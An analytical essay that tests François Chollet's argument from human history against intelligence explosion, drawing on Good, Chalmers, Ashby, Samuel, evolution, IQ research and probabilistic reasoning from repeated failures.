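# Can an intelligence design a greater one? The argument from human history and its weaknesses

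## The argument that no brain has designed a greater one

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to make improvements. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect a capable enough machine to improve itself this way and soon far surpass human ability, an outcome they call an intelligence explosion. In November 2017 François Chollet, a Google researcher who had created the programming library Keras, published an essay titled *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. One of its arguments, the single-brain argument, comes from human history. Billions of people have lived, and none of them, working alone, designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet concluded that no single human can, and that a future AI will be no more able to do so.

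### Good's reasoning about machines that design machines

Chollet was answering a line of thought that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) proposed that people could put a "good enough" machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and people would never need to invent anything again. He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

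The argument is very short, and it skips a step. Being a better designer than people does not by itself mean being able to design something better than oneself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument and fills the gap. Suppose that people design the first machine that surpasses them. That machine is, by assumption, one that people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than the best one people could make, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

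How far intelligence can rise this way depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it might fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a greater one, but none is more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

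Good's machine is more intelligent than any one person, but the chain requires a machine that is a better designer than its builder. That builder may be several thousand engineers with chip factories, libraries and a century of computer science behind them. A machine cleverer than each of those engineers could still be a worse designer than all of them together, and Chollet's argument relies on this possibility.

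### Three questions that people run together

Much of the dispute over intelligence explosions comes from treating three questions as one: whether an intelligence can make a greater one at all, by any means and with any amount of help; whether a single system can do it unaided; and whether the process would be fast. A yes to the first leaves the other two open. A company might build an AI more capable than any of its employees, but that wouldn't show whether the AI could build the next one alone.

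Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and calls the two logically independent. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. An unlimited number of doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, though physical limits would stop any real series. The designers need not become any cleverer for this to happen. Conversely, machines could grow steadily more intelligent through generations that take decades each. Good (1962) did expect speed, predicting that fields such as medicine "would make giant strides every month".

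Inconsistent use of the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Some leading AI companies apply it to any AI contribution to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The looser definition covers a practice that is already years old, since John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Tom Cunningham catalogued the competing terms in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and found that most were never used again after they were coined.

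The technology writer Ramez Naam separates the claim that AI can improve itself unaided from the claim that this improvement would be explosive. An argument against one of these claims does not weaken the other. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* sorts AI self-improvement into five types, from tools that make human researchers more productive, through increasing degrees of autonomy, to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

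### Chollet's argument in steps

Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes the central passage of the 2017 essay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes much of the rest in its rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The summary below combines the passages they quote.

1. No human brain, on its own, has designed an intelligence greater than itself.
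2. If a single brain could do this, it would have happened already, over billions of trials.
3. So a single human brain cannot do it.
4. A superhuman AI will be in the same position: it will not be able to develop an AI greater than itself.

A trial is whatever one counts as a single attempt when using past failures to estimate the chance of success. Chollet counts each human life as a trial. He calls the claim about single brains "a purely empirical statement", but only step 1 describes what has happened. Step 3 is about what *could* happen, so step 2 has to justify the inference from step 1 to step 3.

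The passage limits its claim to a brain working "on its own" and within "a single lifetime". Without these two qualifications, the argument would have to cover teams and research programs that pass their results from one generation to the next. Chollet's claim also shifts slightly, from designing a *greater* intelligence to saying that one human in one lifetime "cannot design intelligence". The second claim is stronger because it denies even the lesser feat. Good's chain requires a greater intelligence, so the first claim is the relevant one.

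Chollet reaches step 4 later in the essay, when he asks whether future superhuman AIs will be able to develop AI greater than themselves. He answers, "No, no more than any of us can." Good imagined an intelligence making a greater one, which makes a greater one in turn. Chollet calls this process recursive intelligence augmentation, and in step 4 he rejects its second stage, in which a superhuman AI makes a greater one.

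The essay supports that line with a reason beyond the analogy between a person and a machine. Chollet holds that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, which includes a brain, a body, an upbringing, an environment and a culture. On this view, improving only the brain would achieve about as much as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. As evidence he cites I.Q. scores, which he says go along with success in life only up to a point. He says there is no evidence that a person with an I.Q. of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an I.Q. of 130. He adds that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and that roughly 50,000 living people score 170 or more but have not made a correspondingly large number of discoveries.

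In Chalmers's terms, this is an objection to the proportionality thesis, and it is probably the best support for step 4. But it compares human brains only with slightly better human brains, so it provides little evidence about a system that differs from people as much as people differ from other animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's reply by asking why the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets does not prove that humans can never walk on the Moon.

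Chollet accepts that superhuman AI is possible, despite what the essay's title suggests. "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI," he writes, and by civilization he means countless people working over long stretches of time with books, computers, mathematics and the internet. So he accepts that an intelligence can make a greater one if civilization counts as the maker, but he rejects the idea that a single system could do it unaided. He argues separately about speed, claiming that civilization's problem-solving ability has grown at a roughly linear pace. That argument does not depend on how many brains have failed to design a greater one.

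That concession limits the single-brain argument to a lone machine that takes over the work of improving AI and leaves everyone else behind. Chollet also expects future AIs to contribute to civilization, which will use them to keep extending what AI can do. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an AI that improves its successors from inside a company, with human colleagues and the scientific literature at hand.

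### Chiang's variant, and a recent restatement

*Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, makes a related case, using the example of a person improving an existing mind rather than designing a new one, as in Chollet's example. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply by the blogger cowtrix, quotes the key passage. Chiang argues that if intelligence explosions worked as their proponents suppose, a person with an I.Q. of 300 should be able to work out how to raise another person's I.Q. from 300 to 350. He sees no reason to believe that intelligence works this way. People have not been able to raise one another's intelligence step by step, with each improved person improving the next.

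Chiang also imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer, run a hundred times faster for a year. He says this is like locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task. The comparison illustrates Chalmers's distinction between a faster mind and a better one. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports Chiang's overall conclusion that an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely one looks at the assumptions behind it.

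The blogger objects that Chiang has rigged the example by choosing a step of 50 points. Getting from 300 to 301 sounds much easier, and fifty such steps cover the same distance. This is partly fair, but fifty steps reach 350 only if each improved person can give the next as large a gain as they received. If the gains shrink along the way, as in Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, small steps don't help. The objection therefore depends on the proportionality thesis, which is roughly what Chiang was doubting. Chiang's example also has a problem, because nobody has an I.Q. of 300 and so history contains no test of the step he describes. It contains only people of ordinary and high ability who failed to make others much cleverer.

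The historical premise is still in use. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), an essay whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, which the author considers the historical norm, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as anyone knows, that has never happened, even with people, since parents do not design their children's brains to be superior to their own. Chollet concludes from a similar premise that an intelligence cannot design a greater one, whereas the essay treats strong recursion as something that would be new and deserves to be taken seriously.

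### What Chollet said later

In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". He said it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. He gave the example of a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. Air friction would keep it from reaching infinite speed, and without air some other limit would. Chollet considered science the best available model of a self-improving superhuman AI. He offered all this as an intuition, saying "I'm not trying to prove anything." He also saw no reason why people would not eventually reach human-level AI.

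Little of this contradicts the 2017 essay, which had already described most systems as recursively self-improving and appealed to bottlenecks. But the emphasis is different. An argument from bottlenecks is about how fast self-improvement goes and where it levels off, so it does not need the claim that a single system can never design a greater one. The word "typically" also leaves room for exceptions.

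His more recent work goes further in that direction. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, a report on a 2025 talk, describes the goal of his new laboratory, Ndea, as an AI that handles unfamiliar problems with little extra training and improves through experience. It would store the abstractions it discovers in a growing library and use them to build later solutions. Summify's *François Chollet* is a machine-written summary of his March 2026 interview with Lightcone, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to the summary, he expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, by about 2030. He thinks its core might fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge, and he wants continuous improvement to happen without human involvement.

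A machine's paraphrase is weak evidence of exact wording, and a laboratory's ambition to build something doesn't prove that it can be built. Still, the ambition is hard to reconcile with step 4. An AI that kept improving without human involvement, including in its ability to build better AI, would be doing what the 2017 essay ruled out. It could still run into bottlenecks, which is all that the 2019 position requires.

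## Is the historical record as the argument says?

Step 1 of the single-brain argument is literally true, since nobody working alone has designed a mind greater than their own. But the sentence Mind Matters quotes from Chollet contains four terms that narrow the claim, "single", "on its own", "designing" and "greater", and each excludes possible counterexamples. Later in the essay, Chollet claims more broadly that no human or other known intelligent entity has ever designed anything smarter than itself. This version omits "on its own", so it depends much more on what counts as design and what counts as greater.

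In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), Ted Chiang compares Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with Saint Anselm's proof of the existence of God. He thinks both conclusions depend heavily on the opening definitions. The same complaint applies to Chollet's premise.

### Programs that outplayed their authors

"Greater" has no agreed measure. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who replied to Chollet in 2017, pointed out that an algorithm already outperformed most people on I.Q. tests, so a test score will not do. The blogger cowtrix adds that AI researchers do not believe a single number could capture intelligence. Two natural readings remain: better than the maker at some demanding task, or better at everything. On the first reading, the premise has been doubtful since the 1950s.

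In 1952 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He was asking, more broadly, whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put into it. A traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that it cannot. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience, so that the environment also contributes to the design.

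Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, worked out the mechanism in more detail. He began with the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He answered with the example of a stoker. Medieval engineers knew that a machine driven by a man could not deliver more work than he put in, yet one man shovelling coal can keep a factory running. The stoker uses a little energy to release a lot, and energy is still conserved at each stage.

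Ashby wanted to do the same with selection, which he took to be the core of intelligence. The hard part is picking the right answer, because any random source will eventually produce every possible one. Someone who chooses which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit selection. If a secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory, the one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit one, since 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000.

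The example also has a weakness, because the extra bits come from a directory that other people compiled. Another of Ashby's examples is a garden sieve, which few people would call intelligent. So his argument shows that a designer's ability does not limit what the designed thing can do, but it falls well short of showing that people can build a greater mind.

Ashby also knew that blind search would often take too long. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 100^1,000 combinations. If a machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. He argued that many real problems break up at least partly this way.

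In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine play, to play checkers better than the person who wrote it. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of terms, such as the advantage in pieces and the freedom to move.

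In one version, a player that Samuel named Alpha adjusted its weights after each move to make its score for the current position match the score it got by looking further ahead. Alpha practised against a second player, Beta, which kept its weights fixed during a game and took over Alpha's weights if Alpha won. The early games were very poor, but by the end of a first series of 28 games, opponents described the program as a better-than-average player.

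Samuel gave the program the rules, the goal and a list of 38 terms, of which it used 16 at a time. He had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own terms. He also fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term; with the opposite sign, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away. Its skill was uneven, and after the 28 games it still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one. Later programs needed less help, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from little more than the rules.

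The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and that opponents saw originality in the programs' tactics and strategy.

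Samuel, whose program had outplayed him, disagreed in a reply that the journal *Science* printed that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the key lines, where he says that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel and Wiener disagree less than they seem to. Samuel denied that machines have a will or intentions of their own, whereas Wiener's checkers example was about how well they perform. Step 1 is about performance, so Samuel's denial does little to defend it. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, the journalist Burck (1964) stated the sceptical view more generally, writing that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. That is true, but a theorem is also a logical consequence of its axioms, and mathematicians can know the axioms for centuries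 without finding the theorem.

Samuel came to expect a great deal of computers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting later on one of Wiener's papers, he noted that computers were doing, or soon would do, many tasks that people had thought of as their own. Wiener expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better, though that level might keep rising.

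### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is harder to dismiss than checkers, which one could call a small world with fixed rules. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes faster algorithms for two classic problems in computer science, and an AI model found the central algorithm.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of research had produced only slight speed-ups that left the exponents at 2 and 3. Many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used that assumption to argue that a long list of other problems must be hard too. The new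 exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995, which refutes the assumption.

The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone would save less than 2 percent of the steps, and the algorithms have enormous fixed overhead.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are needed. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry. The new algorithm starts from a 1982 method by Coppersmith, which splits the job into smaller and smaller multiplications, and skips every branch that leads only to unneeded entries. This saves enough work because the needed entries share most of their branches.

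An employee of the AI company Anthropic had set an internal version of its model Claude to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography. It was meant to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard, but instead it found an algorithm that solves that problem faster. Claude produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the session, with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and an internal Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The two researchers mention in a footnote that they had already tried similar approaches, using other identities, without success.

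Machine-made proofs can also be very large. Anthropic documents another proof by Claude, begun in August 2026, that contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean code.

The model succeeded on 3SUM where specialists had tried a similar idea and failed, and its makers did not have the answer to give it. If being better than one's makers at a demanding intellectual task is enough to count as "greater", people have already made something greater than themselves, and at a task that was not a game. The result does not show that the model is better at every intellectual activity, which was Good's standard for an ultraintelligent machine.

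Even by the easier standard, step 1 still holds as Chollet worded it, because a company built the model, not a single brain. The model also drew on human work, since Coppersmith's method was already published. The premise therefore now depends heavily on the words "single" and "on its own".

### What one person can make

Leonard Read, an American advocate of free markets, published *I, Pencil* in 1958, an essay written in the voice of a pencil. Read argued that no single person knows how to make one. Loggers cut down the cedar with saws that other people made, miners dig the graphite, and others supply the clay, lacquer, brass and eraser. He used the example to argue that markets coordinate all these people without anyone planning the whole, but it is just as useful here.

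Probably none of the billions of people who have ever lived has made a modern pencil alone, from raw materials and with only self-made tools, but nobody concludes that humans cannot make pencils or improve them. The same is true of nearly every modern artefact. As Vinding describes it in *When Machines Improve Machines*, people use an enormous collection of existing tools to build new ones, which then usually join the collection. We should therefore expect that no unaided brain has designed a greater intelligence, even if doing so were no harder than making a pencil.

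Chollet could accept all of this, since he holds that civilization, not the individual brain, solves hard problems. But then the failure of every individual brain to design a greater intelligence adds almost nothing to his view, because no brain has produced a bicycle or a computer on its own either.

Alternatively, "on its own" can be read more loosely, so that a person may use tools and knowledge that others have produced. Samuel is then nearly a counterexample. He worked in his spare time on an IBM 704, and other programmers helped him now and then, but he did most of the detailed work himself. To exclude him, one has to say that checkers is too narrow to count, so the argument again depends on what "greater" means. The looser reading also reduces the historical evidence, because almost everyone who has ever lived died before there were computers to program.

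Dropping "single" as well leaves very little of the premise that Chollet would want to defend, since he expects civilization to succeed.

### Intelligence without a designer

The word "design" excludes the most important case, human evolution. Humans descend from animals with much smaller brains, none of which could do mathematics. Natural selection produced the change without any plan. Offspring varied, and the variations that spread were those that helped their carriers survive and reproduce. No animal designed its descendants, so step 1 remains true, but greater intelligence did come from lesser. This also happens on a small scale whenever parents have a child who is cleverer than they are.

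Ashby saw a close formal similarity between Darwinian selection and his own amplifier, in which a random source supplies candidates and a test keeps the ones that work. Machine learning is somewhat similar. Samuel chose a procedure that found the final weights in his program, rather than choosing the weights himself. Engineers who train a modern AI model likewise choose its structure, data and training method, and the training then sets billions of numbers that nobody picked.

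Those engineers did not design the model's intelligence, if designing means understanding and specifying every part. But an AI would not need to design its successor in that sense either. It could set up a process that produces one, as the engineers did.

Chiang is sceptical of this route. He says its defenders imply that brains and programs have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone only has to find. cowtrix answers that AI has one such knob, computing power, and that people don't have to understand the finished network for it to work. That seems right about how developers build models today, but it leaves open how far adding computing power can raise intelligence.

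Some authors go further and use evolution to estimate how hard the job is. Good observed in 1962 that only a million years of evolution had been in human form. He inferred that the main problem was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more.

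In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a gap in this kind of reasoning. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live somewhere that it did evolve, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion. Human existence is therefore poor evidence that the process was easy. It may have needed a run of luck that engineers could not wait for.

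Shulman and Bostrom then looked for evidence less distorted by this selection effect. Octopuses, crows and elephants can all solve fairly complex problems, and much of that ability evolved separately from our own. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the octopuses' abilities are some evidence that evolution can produce such abilities without extraordinary luck. These animals don't show how likely the last steps to human intelligence were, because only our ancestors took them. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the argument from evolution survives at least in part, and that how much survives depends on disputed principles for reasoning from one's own existence.

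Their caveat is about difficulty, not possibility. However lucky evolution was, it is an existence proof, a working example that shows something is physically possible. It rules out any general law that intelligence can come only from an equal or greater intelligence. Chollet doesn't assert such a law, but without one his premise only describes what people have failed to do.

### Raising human intelligence

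Chiang's version of the argument is about improving minds rather than designing them, which researchers have measured. People do raise one another's test scores, mainly by running schools.

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 participants in all, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018). Children who score well tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what school does. To get around this, the two psychologists used three kinds of study:

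| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | Gain per extra year, in I.Q. points |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for a score from before the extra schooling | about 1.2 |
| Using a change in policy that kept pupils in school longer | about 2.1 |
| Comparing children born just before and just after a school-entry cutoff | about 5.2 |

The estimates differ a lot, but all are positive. None measures whether pupils who gain go on to become teachers who give the next class a larger gain, as Chiang's example requires.

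Average IQ scores also rose during the twentieth century, by roughly three points a decade in many countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who found a rise of nearly 14 points in the United States between 1932 and 1978. Taken at face value, the rise would put the average person of 1900 at about 70 on today's scale, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which is hard to believe. The gains were much larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic. Some of the rise probably reflects practice with abstract problems rather than greater general ability.

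William Dickens and Flynn proposed in 2001 that rising ability reinforces itself, up to a point. In their model, people who become a little abler find more demanding work and company, which makes them abler still. A rise in the average also makes everyone's surroundings more demanding.

Feedback of this kind need not produce unlimited growth, as Chalmers's series of shrinking improvements showed. If each point gained leads to only another half point, an initial gain of 3 points grows toward a total of 6 but never exceeds it.

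The measured scores look more like the case that levels off. They rose fairly steadily for decades instead of accelerating, and in several rich countries they have since stalled or fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found a decline among Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s, even when they compared brothers. So Chiang is right that people have not set off runaway growth in their own intelligence, though they have made more progress than his example suggests.

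Whether this matters for machines is a separate question. In 1956, Ashby noted that tests found few people with an I.Q. above 150 and none above 200, and he took this as a reason to stop looking for cleverer people. He compared the search to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. Watt's steam engine eventually multiplied a worker's strength without the need for stronger muscles.

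## What billions of failures can and cannot prove

Step 2 of the single-brain argument is supposed to derive a limit on what a brain *can* do from a record of failure. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, Chollet reasons that without such a limit, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". This is a claim about probability, and mathematicians have studied such inferences since the eighteenth century.

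### The rule of succession

The best-known tool is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next trial. After *n* straight failures, this is 1/(*n* + 2). Ten failures give 1/12, and no number of failures brings the chance to zero.

The rule follows from three assumptions. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. The trials are independent, like tosses of a coin. Before the first trial, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this last assumption a uniform prior, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

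For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is tiny when *p* is large, so a run of failures shifts belief toward small values of *p*. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the average value of *p* is then

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, each with a sunrise, and put the odds of another tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Many later writers mocked this. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what makes the sun rise. The rule measures only the support from repetition. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's founding essay on the subject, had already warned that such calculations "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature".

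The warning matters for step 2 because someone with a good theory of why a brain cannot design a greater one could be much more confident than any count of failures allows. Chollet has a theory, that intelligence belongs to a whole situation and not just to a brain. But if confidence in step 2 comes from this theory, the billions of failures add little to it.

### Counting every human life

To apply the rule, we need the number of trials. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of people born by 2022 at about 117 billion. The figure is rough, since there are no population data for more than 99 percent of human existence. A blog post, *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), reports a failed attempt to reproduce the Bureau's method and questions the very low life expectancy it assumes. Even an error of a factor of two would make little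 difference here.

After 117 billion failures, the rule gives the next life a chance of success of about 1 in 117 billion. After *n* failures, the chance that the next *t* lives all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *t* + 1), because most terms in the product cancel. For the next 8 billion lives, roughly as many as there are people alive today, this is 93.6 percent. The rule therefore gives about a 6 percent chance that at least one of those people designs a greater intelligence alone.

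The 6 percent shows how little even a huge number of failures supports the claim that nobody will ever succeed, though it isn't a reliable forecast, because it depends on assumptions that don't hold here. By the same formula, the chance that the next 117 billion people also fail is only 50 percent, and the chance that people keep failing forever is zero. The philosopher C. D. Broad found in 1918 that the formula also holds for a finite population in which each member comes up only once, as people do. According to Zabell, this low support for general laws seemed at the time a serious setback for attempts to justify them by counting cases.

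Doctors often use a simpler rule that needs no prior. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the highest risk reasonably consistent with that record is about 3/*n*. A hundred operations without a death, for example, are compatible with a death rate of up to 3 percent. This "rule of three" finds the risk *p* at which *n* operations without a complication would have a 5 percent chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

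For 117 billion lives, the upper bound is about 2.6 in 100 billion per life. A chance that small would still give 8 billion people about a 19 percent chance of at least one success. The true chance per life could be far lower, or zero.

Treating "never yet" as "cannot" can lead to serious mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders. About 13,000 babies had tested negative before her, all correctly, so the test had never produced a false alarm. If it could not produce one, Casey was certainly ill. But only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. If the false-alarm rate was at the rule-of-three bound, the chance that Casey had the disorder was 1.8 percent.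 With the paper's best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3 percent.

### The same count in 1902

By the end of 1902, nobody had made a sustained, controlled flight in a powered aeroplane. About 104.7 billion people had been born by then, based on the Population Reference Bureau's total for 1900 plus births at the rate of the time. The rule of three would have put the chance of success at no more than 2.9 in 100 billion per life, almost the same as today's bound for designing a greater intelligence. The rule of succession would have given about a 1 in 1,600 chance that at least one person born the next year would ever do it.

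Orville and Wilbur Wright were in their thirties when they first flew in December 1903, so this calculation would have counted them as failures a year earlier. The 117 billion people counted as failures today likewise include about 8 billion who are still alive and could yet succeed. Counting those 8 billion as future trials instead raises the 6.4 percent only to 6.8 percent, so the mistake is minor.

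A more serious mistake is to assume that the chance of success stays the same over time. Someone born in 1870 had a much better chance of building an aeroplane than someone born in 1370, because engines and gliders had improved. The billions of earlier failures were mostly evidence about what people could do without engines. The example shows that a record of failure this long can come just before a first success, though not that designing a greater intelligence is possible.

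### When absence is strong evidence

The rule of succession has another limitation that works against Chollet. Its uniform prior spreads belief evenly over every chance from 0 to 1, so it gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. The rule therefore can't show that something is impossible, however many failures we observe. A fair test of step 2 has to treat impossibility as a separate hypothesis with its own starting probability.

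Suppose that we begin by giving even odds to whether a lone brain can design a greater one. Let *q* be the chance that somebody would have done it by now if it were possible. If it is impossible, the absence of any success is certain. If it is possible, the absence has probability 1 − *q*. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that it is possible as

0.5(1 − *q*) ÷ [0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.5] = (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*).

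| If it is possible, chance that it would have happened by now | Chance that it is possible, given that it has not happened |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 1% | almost 50% |

The absence of any success is strong evidence only if we should have expected one. For example, an empty garage is good evidence that you don't own a car, but poor evidence that nobody has ever hidden a coin there. When Chollet writes that success "would have already occurred", he is in effect claiming that *q* is close to 1, and he supports that claim with the number of trials.

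That number is enough only if each life had a large enough chance of success. If the average chance was one in a billion, 117 billion lives would almost certainly have produced a success. If it was one in a trillion, the chance of at least one success, *q*, is only about 11 percent, and the record is weak evidence. So the record shows that success must be extraordinarily rare among people like those who have lived so far. If "cannot" means only this, the record supports Chollet. But this claim is much weaker than saying that success is impossible, and it leaves open what a person with better tools could do.

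One way to get near-certainty from the count alone is to keep the even odds on impossibility and assume that, if the feat is possible, every chance of success per life from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 117 billion failures, the probability that the feat is possible is then about 1 in 117 billion. But this assumption implies that, if the feat is possible, the first human ever born had an even chance of achieving it. The same calculation in 1902 would have put the probability that powered flight was possible at about 1 in 105 billion.

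Observers may also be unable to see certain past successes. If someone long ago had designed a greater intelligence and it had replaced humanity, there would be no human historians to record it. People who look back will therefore always find that this has not happened, however likely it was. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) applies the same principle to a simpler case. If a researcher starts a data series at the first recorded pandemic, the series is certain to contain at least one, so that first pandemic provides no information about how often pandemics occur.

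How much this weakens step 2 depends on how many successes would have removed the observers. If success was 90 percent likely, as in one row of the table, and half of all successes would have left no observers, then 18 percent of the histories with observers would contain no success. The final probability would rise from 9 to about 15 percent. If every success would have removed the observers, the record would provide no evidence.

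This reasoning relies on disputed principles about what one can infer from one's own existence, like those Shulman and Bostrom encountered when they considered evolution. It probably matters little in practice, because hardly anyone before the twentieth century had a realistic chance of building a thinking machine.

### What counts as a trial

The Population Reference Bureau estimates that life expectancy at birth was about 10 years for most of human history. If that is right, a large share of the billions of people Chollet counts as trials died in childhood. Almost none of those who grew up tried to design an intelligence, so it seems odd to say that a Bronze Age farmer, for example, failed to do so.

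The trials are not independent either. If a thousand people without a key fail to open a locked door, the last few hundred failures add almost nothing to the first few, because everyone failed for the same reason. The failures are also poor evidence about what will happen when somebody brings a key. People born before computers likewise shared many reasons for failing to design a greater intelligence.

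The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The table shows the rule of succession applied to the same history, counted in four ways. The calculations use an assumed total of about 1.35 billion births over the next ten years.

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Chance of at least one success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A year since the first modern humans | about 192,000 | 0.005% |
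| A human life | about 117 billion | 1% |
| The life of someone alive in 1950 or born since | about 12 billion | 10% |
| A year since AI research began in 1956 | 70 | 12% |

The answers range from about 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 8, even though every row describes the same world. A better trial than any of these would be one person's serious attempt to design a general intelligence alone, with the necessary tools and knowledge, but nobody has counted such attempts. If 10,000 of them have failed, the rule gives about an even chance that at least one of the next 10,000 will succeed.

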